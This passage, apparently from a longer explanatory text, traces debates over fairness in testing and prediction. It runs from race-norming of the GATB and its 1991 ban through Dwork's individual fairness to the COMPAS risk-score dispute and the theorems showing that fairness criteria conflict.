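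The measure of performance was usually a supervisor's rating, which could be biased. In earlier research, white supervisors had rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, and Black supervisors had rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. But a review of 53 studies found that the racial gap in objective measures, such as units produced, was about the same size as the gap in ratings. Both gaps were much smaller than the gap in test scores.

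### Who bears the errors

The committee's main argument for adjusting scores started from that difference. A weak test gives low scores to many people who would do the job well, and a group with a lower average score has more of these people, even if the test treats every low scorer alike.

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* illustrates this with a study of 136 working carpenters. The committee divided them by test result and supervisor's rating, using arbitrary cutoffs.

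| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| White, good worker | 60 | 11 |
| White, poor worker | 9 | 11 |
| Black, good worker | 8 | 8 |
| Black, poor worker | 5 | 24 |

Among the good workers, 15% of white carpenters and 50% of Black carpenters failed the test. The true positive rates are therefore 85% and 50%, so the test violates what is now called equal opportunity, the criterion Cole had proposed in 1973. But among those who passed, 87% of white carpenters and 62% of Black carpenters were good workers, so the same test favors Black applicants by predictive parity.

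The committee recognized that both comparisons expressed legitimate ideas of fairness and that, as Darlington had shown, they usually conflict. It gave priority to the first because it believed the "inadequacies of the technology" should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination, a moral judgment that does not follow from the carpenters' figures.

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee went further and wanted the job offices to stop using the test. He called relying on such tests an "affirmative-action program for whites", because poor performers were more likely to pass if they were white and good performers were more likely to fail if they were Black. The National Academies committee agreed that this pattern existed but said he was wrong to conclude that the test underpredicted Black workers' performance.

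### Two ways to adjust the scores

Within-group scoring removes the whole gap in average scores. The committee also described a "performance-based" adjustment, which removes only the part of the gap that a difference in job performance doesn't account for. Let m be the gap in average test scores and r the correlation between score and performance, with both measured in standard deviations. The adjustment adds this amount to each minority applicant's score:

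(1 − r²) × m

If one regression line fits both groups, a test gap of m goes with a performance gap of r × m, where r is the correlation between test scores and performance. Predicting test scores from performance multiplies by r again, so the performance gap accounts for r²m of the test gap. The remaining (1 − r²)m separates people who would perform equally well, so the rule adds it to the lower-scoring group's scores. For a perfect test, r is 1 and the adjustment is zero. If r is 0.3 and the test gap is one standard deviation, the adjustment is 0.91 standard deviations, almost as much as within-group scoring adds.

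Suppose an office uses such a test to refer the top 20% of white applicants. An applicant counts as "able" if they would perform at least as well as the average white applicant. If the distributions are normal and one regression line fits both groups, the office refers 27% of the able white applicants, and 67% of the white applicants it refers are able. The table shows the results for Black applicants at the same cutoff.

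| Scoring rule | Black applicants referred | Able Black applicants referred | Share of those referred who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3% | 6% | 65% |
| Performance-based | 18% | 26% | 56% |
| Within-group | 20% | 29% | 55% |

Raw scores come close to predictive parity (65% against 67%) but give an able Black applicant less than a quarter of an able white applicant's chance of selection. The performance-based rule comes close to equal true positive rates (26% against 27%). Within-group scoring, which aims at demographic parity, gives able Black applicants a slightly higher chance than able white applicants. With a weak test, a rule that achieves either demographic parity or equal true positive rates will come close to achieving the other. With a much better test, the two criteria would require different selection rates, and within-group scoring would overcompensate.

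The committee recommended continuing to adjust the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants, and slightly preferred within-group scoring because it was easier to run. It wanted employers to see two figures for each applicant: a percentile that named the comparison group, and the applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. It said the existing practice of hiding the comparison group from applicants was deceptive.

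It also suggested a compromise, in which an office would refer everyone who qualified under either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer asks for four candidates. The office would refer three white applicants and one Black applicant using raw scores, or one white applicant and three Black applicants using adjusted scores. The combined list has three white and three Black applicants. Nobody loses a referral, though each white applicant faces more competition for the job.

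### The case against race-norming

Gottfredson and other critics objected first on grounds of individual merit. For every person who got a referral because of the adjustment, someone with a higher score did not get one, and the committee gave no weight to that person's claim in its analysis. The committee's report had noted that preferences were not new, since job offices already gave veterans priority. But veterans' preference rewards something the person did, and the critics denied that race was a relevant qualification.

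They also thought the remedy did not fit the problem. The test's errors also hurt white applicants with low scores, who got no help. Among Black applicants, the adjustment first helped those with the highest scores, because offices referred people from the top down. Able people whom the test had ranked lowest might still get nothing, even though their rejection was the reason for the policy. The committee could reply only that a larger number of able Black applicants would get referrals, even if nobody could say which ones the test had misjudged.

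Gottfredson used the committee's carpenter example to challenge it on productivity. She simulated an adjustment that let 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters pass instead of 8, roughly matching the white rate. It also raised the number of poorly performing Black carpenters who passed from 5 to 17, more than half of all the Black carpenters who passed. An employer who hired them all could come to associate being Black with being bad at the job.

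That example overstates the usual loss. Good workers made up 78% of the white carpenters and 36% of the Black carpenters, which implies a performance gap of more than one standard deviation. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, puts the typical gap at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.3, as in the worked example above, the share of able people among the Black applicants referred falls from 65% to about 55%.

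The benefit of selecting workers by test score is roughly proportional to the correlation between scores and job performance, so the committee used that correlation to estimate the overall loss from within-group scoring. Within-group scoring reduced the correlation from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the test overpredicts Black workers' performance. An employer would therefore lose about a tenth to a fifth of the test's benefit. The committee considered this loss trivial for an employer that takes one applicant in three, but not for one with 10 or 20 good candidates per opening.

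Gottfredson accused the committee of choosing low estimates of the test's accuracy, which made larger adjustments look necessary. Later researchers agreed that the estimates were too low. But under the committee's formula, a correlation of 0.5 would still give an adjustment of 0.75 standard deviations, so the low estimates affect the size of the adjustment more than the case for making one.

Gottfredson's most damaging criticism was that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding. It had written that the unequal burden of errors "provides scientific grounds" for raising minority scores. The burden is unequal, but the same statistics show just as clearly that raw scores come closer to predictive parity. Gottfredson wanted anyone who cared more about one kind of error to say so and give it a numerical weight, as in the expected-utility approach. Statistics alone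 can't justify her own preference for selecting by predicted performance either, since it means accepting an employer's mistakes about able people as long as output stays high.

### The 1991 ban and separate thresholds

The Labor Department proposed suspending the test for two years while it worked on improvements, but Congress acted before the department issued a final order. According to Gottfredson, the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative record of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, agreed to a ban on race-norming.

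Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers and employment agencies to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended within-group scoring and also ruled out the performance-based version. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights observed in 1993 that job offices still using the GATB had no clear guidance on whether the unadjusted test would count as valid for a broad range of jobs.

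Machine-learning researchers later proposed giving each group its own threshold to equalize true positive rates or both error rates. In hiring, the words "different cutoff scores" seem to describe that method exactly. If the scoring program counts as a test, an employer that invited men who scored above 0.6 and women who scored above 0.5 would have little defense.

The ban's reach beyond that case is less clear. In an official opinion, *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), the Wisconsin Attorney General read it narrowly. Wisconsin's civil service normally sent the top 5 to 10 scorers for interviews, but could add up to three people of a specified race or sex who had also passed the exam. The Attorney General found this lawful because everyone faced the same pass mark and nobody's score changed. The Attorney General relied on statements by members of Congress that they were targeting race-norming,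 which misled employers about how applicants had done, and not how employers used accurately reported scores.

Yet the effect is much like lowering the threshold for the added candidates, at least at the interview stage, and a court that looked at effects could treat the two as the same. "Banding" raises similar doubts. An employer using it treats scores as equal if they differ by less than the test's margin of error, then picks minority applicants first within each band. Gottfredson calculated that a band on one common test could be almost a full standard deviation wide, about the size of the racial gap, and called the method another technical pretext.

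It is also unclear how the ban applies to a developer who chooses a model partly for its results by race, then uses the same formula and cutoff for everyone. This looks lawful under the Wisconsin Attorney General's reasoning, since nobody adjusts a score after the test, but it looks unlawful under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, which focuses on the employer's purpose. Section 106 covers only hiring and promotion, so the legality of separate thresholds for loans depends on other laws.

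## Individual fairness and the rule of treating like cases alike, 2012

Critics of race-norming objected on behalf of individual applicants, but criteria based on group rates do not compare individuals. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed a criterion, now called individual fairness, that compares people in pairs. They presented it at a computer science conference in 2012.

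### Credit card offers and online tracking

The five authors started from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report on a company that tracked people's browsing, shopping and location and sorted them into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", had a median household income just over $50,000 and consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education. Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The authors worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups toward worse credit offers. They had similar concerns about life insurers, which were experimenting with using data on food purchases and exercise habits to assess applicants.

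As in insurance, leaving out race or sex would not help much, because a long browsing history can reveal both. "Fairness Through Awareness" also lists "reverse tokenism" as a practice to prevent, in which a bank turns down one outstanding white applicant so that it can point to that person when a rejected Black applicant alleges discrimination.

"Fairness Through Awareness" cites two books by the philosopher John Rawls, along with John Roemer's work on equality of opportunity. It takes from Rawls the idea that the standard of similarity should be public and open to revision. But Dwork and her coauthors also thank a colleague for pointing them to the key philosophical works, which suggests that the formula did not come from philosophy. Its mathematical form comes from differential privacy, which Dwork had helped develop. Differential privacy requires a database to give nearly the same answers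 whether or not it includes any one person. Individual fairness places the same kind of limit on how differently two similar people can be treated.

### A limit on differences in treatment

The definition begins with a distance, d(x, y), between any two people. It is 0 if they are alike for the task at hand and close to 1 if they are very different. The decision rule, M, then gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a definite outcome. Individual fairness limits how far these probabilities may differ:

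D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair x and y

D measures how much two people's outcome distributions differ. In the simplest version, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

Suppose a college measures the distance between two applicants by dividing the gap in their SAT scores by 1,000. Ana, who belongs to a disadvantaged group, scores 1300. Ben and Carl, who do not, score 1400 and 1300. Under Rule 1, Ben has a 60% chance of admission, and Ana and Carl have 50%. Under Rule 2, Ana and Ben have 60% and Carl has 50%. The college later decides that disadvantage lowers the scores of Ana's group by about 100 points, so it adds 100 to Ana's score before measuring distances.

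| Pair | Distance, raw scores | Distance, adjusted scores | Difference in chances, Rule 1 | Difference in chances, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ana and Carl | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With raw scores, Rule 1 passes and Rule 2 fails, because Rule 2 gives Ana and Carl different chances even though they have the same score. With adjusted scores, Rule 2 passes and Rule 1 fails, because Rule 1 gives Ana a lower chance than Ben.

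The scale of the distance matters too. If the college divided score gaps by 200, Ben's lead over Carl would allow a difference of 50 percentage points instead of 10. *FairExpand* (2025) writes the definition with an explicit constant multiplying the distance, which makes the choice of scale easier to see.

The condition limits how much two people's chances can differ, but not who gets the better chance. If similarity is measured by raw scores, the college could give Ana and Carl a 60% chance and Ben 50% and still satisfy it. Dwork and colleagues wanted to leave companies this freedom, since one advertiser may want people with good credit and another people with bad credit. The company assigns a loss to each possible outcome, and an optimization program finds the rule with the lowest expected loss that satisfies the condition for every pair of people.

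But the condition does rule out most ordinary cutoffs. If the college admits everyone who scores at least 1350, an applicant with 1350 is certain to get in and one with 1340 is certain not to, although the distance between them is 0.01. Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for definite yes-or-no decisions. A cutoff can still satisfy the condition if the applicants fall into clusters that are far apart. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a very similar principle would forbid a minimum driving age. A college that adopts individual fairness therefore has to hold something like a lottery among borderline applicants, which many people would consider less fair than a cutoff.

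### Demographic parity and affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues argue that demographic parity is not a sufficient test of fairness because a company can pass it while treating individuals badly. In one of their examples, the most talented minority students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the majority. A firm that recruits only from economics courses could hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the best minority candidates because it ignored group membership.

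In another example, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit, without trying to choose the strongest. When they do badly, the firm has an excuse for not hiring them. Friedler and colleagues answer that an auditor who looked at final hires instead of interviews would catch this. That is a fair point, but a firm could also deliberately hire weak minority candidates, and equal hiring rates would not reveal it. The examples show that demographic parity does not guarantee fairness, but they leave open whether fairness requires it.

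Individual fairness sometimes produces demographic parity too. The earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching the members of one group with the members of the other. Under individual fairness, the groups' selection rates cannot differ by more than this distance. If everyone in Ana's group scores 100 points below a counterpart in Ben's, the earthmover distance is 0.1, and the rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points. After the college adds 100 points, the distance is 0, so any rule that satisfies individual fairness also satisfies demographic parity.

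Individual fairness is harder to reconcile with demographic parity when groups are far apart. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives the example of a minority that makes up 10% of the population. By credit score, 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority fall into a low-scoring cluster, far from everyone else. A lender could show this cluster a worse loan offer and still satisfy individual fairness. A hostile lender could instead show it an insulting message, which would drive away most of the minority but only a small share of the majority. If the lender also had to satisfy demographic parity, it could do little except treat everyone the same.

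The solution in "Fairness Through Awareness", called "fair affirmative action", requires demographic parity and applies the individual condition in full only within each group. The program matches each minority member with majority members, keeping the total distance small, and gives the minority member the same treatment as their matches. When the distance depends on a single score, this pairs the top scorers in one group with the top scorers in the other, much as race-normed percentiles did.

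They also suggest changing the distance, on the theory that scores miss potential that people had no chance to develop. The decisions could be the same either way, but the college would have to explain them differently to Carl. If it relaxes the condition, it admits that it treated him worse than someone similar in order to equalize rates. If it changes the distance, it tells him that Ana was the stronger candidate.

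### Aristotle and the emptiness objection

Binns connects the criterion to a maxim associated with Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Dwork and colleagues do not cite Aristotle. Guion had applied the same idea to hiring in 1966.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, explain that Aristotle also wanted unequals treated unequally. In private exchanges, such as contracts, it doesn't matter who the parties are. But when a government distributes something, each person's share should be proportional to their worthiness. People have to decide politically what counts as worthiness.

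Individual fairness keeps only the part of the rule about treating equals equally. As *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes, a system can make the same decision for very different people without violating it. Fleisher gives the example of a college that rejects every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded there have good reason to call it unfair. Fleisher doubts that fairness and justice can be separated neatly enough to call the policy bad but not unfair, and adds that a criterion that permitted such decisions would be less useful for making machine learning ethical. In practice, a college that wants students would not reject everyone, but that protection comes from the college's interests rather than the criterion.

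The older objection is that Aristotle's maxim has no content. Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that it can't be applied until someone uses other values to decide which people and which treatments are alike. Once that is decided, Westen thought, the maxim is superfluous. If the law gives every adult citizen a vote, a citizen turned away at the polls can appeal to that law without mentioning equality. Westen wanted lawyers to abandon the rhetoric of equality.

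Critics replied that this shows only that the maxim is insufficient. It may still be necessary, because under it a difference in treatment matters and needs a reason. Westen's claim was absolute, so a single counterexample would refute it, and Anthony D'Amato offered a hypothetical one from constitutional law in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*. Westen (1983) held to his original view in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, arguing that equality is empty by its meaning.

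Other scholars have looked for a version of the maxim that does have content. They suggest that treating one person a certain way is itself a reason to treat that person's equals the same way. Suppose a teacher gives one student an extension that the rules do not allow. The rules give a classmate in the same position no claim to an extension, but the classmate may still have a claim because the first student got one. If so, the maxim adds something to the rules.

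The similarity distance is open to Westen's objection. Fleisher compares two universities whose admissions systems both use race. One system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to test preparation. Each system satisfies individual fairness for some choice of distance. To tell them apart, we have to judge when it is fair to treat race as relevant, and the formula does not determine this. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, though it can help detect unfairness once people have made these judgments.

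Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance between individuals or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they say their method works whether or not that distance is correct. But they also say that it expresses "ground truth", which makes it sound like something one could simply measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that similarity between people is a contested idea and that papers on individual fairness often play this down. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that defining the distance would seem to require solving a fairness problem first.

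The formula still has some content of its own. Whatever the distance, it forbids most cutoffs as long as applicants are spread fairly evenly. It also gives individuals a way to prove a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, propose that any failure of an individual fairness criterion should leave finite evidence. Here that evidence is a single pair of people, so once the distance is public, Ana can prove her case by comparing her outcome with Ben's.

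The formula also assumes that a single number can express how alike two people are. Fleisher argues that for many tasks no such number exists. In his example, an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If "can't choose" means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, then Claire is as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after the retake. That contradicts the fact that the higher score clearly brings Claire closer to the ideal.

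A college could accept the inaccuracy for a difference this small. It could give the 20 points a distance of 0.02, so that they would change Claire's chances by at most two percentage points. The objection is stronger when the college has to decide how much charity work equals a science prize, because any answer will be partly arbitrary and will affect who gets in.

### Two worldviews

Friedler and colleagues spell out the beliefs about data that different fairness criteria depend on. They distinguish the traits a college cares about, such as perseverance, from what it can record, such as answers to a survey about perseverance. They describe two possible beliefs, or worldviews, about how the traits relate to the records.

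Under the "what you see is what you get" view, the distances between people in the records closely match the real distances. Under the "we're all equal" view, the real traits have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large gap between groups in the records comes from biased measurement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines both views in terms of the true outcome Y′, the recorded outcome Y and the group Z. Y′ = Y under the first view, and Y′ is independent of Z under the second.

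| If the truth is that | Individual fairness, applied to the records | Equal outcomes for groups |
|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | Treats people who are really similar similarly | Treats some of them differently |
| We're all equal, and measurement is biased | Carries the bias into the decisions | Prevents discrimination between groups |

Friedler and colleagues prove the two favorable results in the table and argue that neither kind of rule works under both worldviews. The choice seems to depend on a factual question that evidence such as research on the SAT might help to answer, but they also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal". Groups may really differ by the time people apply to college, for reasons such as school quality, and the college may decide that it should not hold those differences against anyone, even if the test measures them accurately.

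Both views can also be wrong, because a weak test can exaggerate a real difference, as Thorndike noticed in 1971. If half of a 100-point gap is real, the college should add 50 points to Ana's score, which puts her at a distance of 0.05 from both Ben and Carl.

Friedler and colleagues place Dwork and colleagues under the "what you see is what you get" worldview, because without that assumption nobody could know the true distance between people. Binns disagrees that individual fairness belongs to one worldview. A college that blames group differences on unjust structures could choose demographic parity, or individual fairness with adjusted scores. A college that attributes them to personal choices could choose calibration, or individual fairness with raw scores. In Binns's view, the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness is a conflict between these assumptions about why groups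 differ.

This explains much of the disagreement, but the paired criteria are not interchangeable. A lender that scores everyone by their group's repayment rate is calibrated, but it can give very different scores to two applicants with identical records. Individual fairness with a raw distance would forbid this. People who agree about the causes of group differences may still disagree about whether the difference in those applicants' scores matters.

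Binns also considers whether individual fairness would let people be judged as individuals. It can't fully do this, because the system still judges everyone with the same recorded features as a class. Driving data has the same limitation.

### Learning the distance from people

Dwork and colleagues suggested asking experts for the distances between some pairs of people and calculating the rest. Later researchers tried easier questions. *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* asks judges about pairs of people and turns their answers into constraints on the system, without assuming that the answers fit a consistent distance measure. This avoids forcing people's moral views into a single scale, but a limited set of answers leaves most pairs unprotected. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a sample of distances cannot guarantee fairness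 for every pair.

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate the distance between people from answers to questions about whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third. They prove that their method quickly finds the true distance if the answers follow a standard statistical model of comparisons. In their experiments, a system that was fair by the estimated distance was about as fair by the true one.

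The proof assumes that there is a true distance and that people's mistakes are random. Fleisher objects that many people share the same biases, often without knowing it. If most judges see Black and white defendants with the same record as less alike than they are, collecting more answers will only produce a more precise estimate of a biased distance. Fleisher therefore recommends checking group outcomes as well.

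*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) tests whether race belongs in the distance. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a given distance treats as very similar but whose risk scores are far apart. If the distance is good, people should find the difference in scores unfair, so each answer of "fair" counts against it. If a distance that includes race does significantly worse than one that leaves it out, the study concludes that race should be ignored. The method can show what the respondents think, but a different public might answer differently, and a majority can be wrong about its obligations to a minority.

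In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten people judged whether the defendants in each pair were similar, using 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles gave age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although a heading told respondents which population they were judging. For pairs that counted as similar, respondents judged how large a gap in risk scores would be acceptable. The researchers decided similarity by majority vote and counted ties as "not similarly situated". If they had counted ties as similar, the same answers would have produced a stricter limit on how differently a system may score two defendants.

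## The COMPAS dispute over criminal risk scores, 2016

American courts and parole boards were using statistics to predict crime long before the COMPAS dispute. In the 1920s and 1930s, sociologists of the Chicago School proposed statistical methods for deciding which prisoners in Illinois should get parole. Ochigame, relying on the critical theorist Bernard Harcourt, writes that such methods spread nationwide only in the 1980s, as part of a strategy called selective incapacitation, which meant locking up the people who seemed most likely to offend again. The US prison population grew dramatically over the same period, although Ochigame calls the relationship between this growth and the spread of statistical methods complex.

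By 2016 dozens of risk assessment tools were in use. One of the most popular was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by the Michigan company Northpointe. Its main scale runs from 1 to 10 and estimates a person's risk of recidivism, or committing another crime. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that such scores might worsen unjust disparities in the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so the investigative news organization ProPublica did its own study.

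### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

ProPublica published its findings in May 2016 under the title "Machine Bias" and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in about 4% of a sample they checked. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court hearings.

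COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The table shows the results for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with two years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
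|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

"Positive" here means the bad outcome, so a false positive is someone rated higher risk who did not reoffend, or at least was not arrested again. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to suffer this error, while white defendants were much more likely to benefit from the opposite error, a lower risk rating despite a later arrest.

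ProPublica took its comparison of error rates from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that another risk tool had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans and 27.7% of white men as high risk. Petersen and Novick had put the same idea into a formula for college and job tests in 1976.

### The replies from Northpointe and Flores

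Northpointe answered with a 37-page paper. It mainly argued that the scores met predictive parity, since about 60% of the people rated higher risk had a new arrest whether they were Black or white. The small difference in the table, 63% against 59%, means the higher-risk label slightly understated the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones. In the passages ProPublica quotes, the company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

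In a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp pointed out that the testing profession already had standards for detecting bias and that ProPublica had not used them. Those standards, which descend from Cleary's work on the SAT, involve checking whether a given score predicts the same result in each group. Flores and colleagues therefore fitted regression models to ProPublica's data and compared the slopes and intercepts for Black and white defendants. They found no significant difference, whether they counted any new arrest or only arrests for violent crimes. Black and white defendants in the same risk category were also rearrested at similar rates.

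| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Some of their other criticisms were weaker. They objected to combining medium and high scores, but when they counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms. They also objected to a model in which ProPublica adjusted for later arrests and still found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. They argued that a score comes before the arrest, so it makes no sense to predict the score from the arrest. Hunter and Schmidt had made a similar complaint about Darlington's no-direct-effect condition in 1976. But ProPublica was asking whether people with the same outcome had received different scores, and any test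 of equalized odds has to compare scores among people with the same outcome.

Flores and colleagues said they wrote their paper because they saw a rare chance to reduce mass incarceration, thought risk scores would help, and feared that one badly conducted study would put policymakers off. They also said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. One of them, Lowenkamp, worked for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which had developed its own risk tool.

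### Fairness to the judge and to the defendant

Northpointe treated fairness as something a vendor owes to the officials who use its scores. In this view, a 7 should mean the same thing to a judge whoever the defendant is. The company dismissed the error rates ProPublica had calculated as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This is true in a narrow sense, since a judge making a decision knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend.

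ProPublica took the side of the defendant who would not have offended again. Such a person has a claim on the court, and ultimately on the state, not to be treated more harshly because of a mistaken forecast. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that due process exists to protect people from false accusations. The statistician Andrew Gelman said that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. In 1973, Cole had divided her selection models in much the same way, according to whether they reflected the institution's interests or the applicant's.

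Defendants need calibration too. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 40% risk for Black defendants, judges who read it the same way for both groups would be too harsh on Black defendants. Neither criterion accounts for the people a released defendant might harm, except through false negatives.

The importance of an error rate also depends on how courts use the score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzes a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants a short penalty and high-risk defendants a long one. Among people who would not offend again, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were 6 and 12 months, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not offend again would receive an average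 of 1.3 months more than white defendants who would not. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and in those cases a false positive may benefit the person scored.

The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and ProPublica itself confused them. In its reply to Northpointe, it wrote that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified", but 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the comparison ProPublica described would have favored Black defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake in stating that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black one. Its evidence was that a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 2.2 for white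 defendants and by 1.6 for Black defendants. But white defendants start from lower odds, and their odds with a higher score are still slightly lower than those of Black defendants with a higher score.

### Why the two criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that both sides' figures had to come out roughly as they did. Suppose a group has N members and a share p of them will have a new arrest. The tool flags some of these people correctly, and their number is TPR × pN, where TPR is the true positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flagged people who have a new arrest. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

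FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The loan example from the start confirms the formula. Predictive value and true positive rate were both 80% in each group, and the base rates were 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The formula gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 for group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 for group B. These match the false positive rates of 30% and 8.6% found by counting.

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. In Broward County, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and true positive rates, the false positive rate would therefore have been 63% higher for Black defendants. The actual gap was 91%, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of rearrested Black defendants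 than of rearrested white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups, in the strict sense that the score equals the observed frequency.
- People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in each group.
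- People who will not have a new arrest get the same average score in each group.

The last two are versions of equalized odds for scores. A short argument shows why the three conflict. Call the average score y for people who will have a new arrest and x for people who will not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

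If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts perfectly. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, a tool can satisfy all three by giving everyone the same score, but that score is of little use. In the loan example, the calibrated scores average 0.70 and 0.66 for people who would repay, and 0.45 and 0.15 for people who would not.

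"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" also proves that even if the three conditions hold only approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a human judge's estimates, so returning to human judgment would not avoid the conflict. In 1971, Darlington had proved a comparable conflict for tests.

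ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported in December 2016 that four groups of scholars had independently reached this conclusion. The headline overstates the result, because unequal error rates are inevitable only for a tool that keeps predictive parity, which the mathematics does not require. Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that error rates were equal for both groups. The predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

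That solution means using a higher cutoff for Black defendants. By the formula above, COMPAS would then have rated as low risk about half of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. Chouldechova calculates that keeping predictive parity and equalizing only the false positive rates would require the tool to rate about 70% of these defendants as low risk.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

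The theorems do not determine which criterion to give up. Several writers have argued that the choice is easy because unequal error rates are not evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes the statistical case. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk and detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. Groups X and Y have 100 defendants each, and every defendant has a risk of either 60% or 20%.

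| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, with a 60% risk | 60 | 20 |
| Released, with a 20% risk | 40 | 80 |
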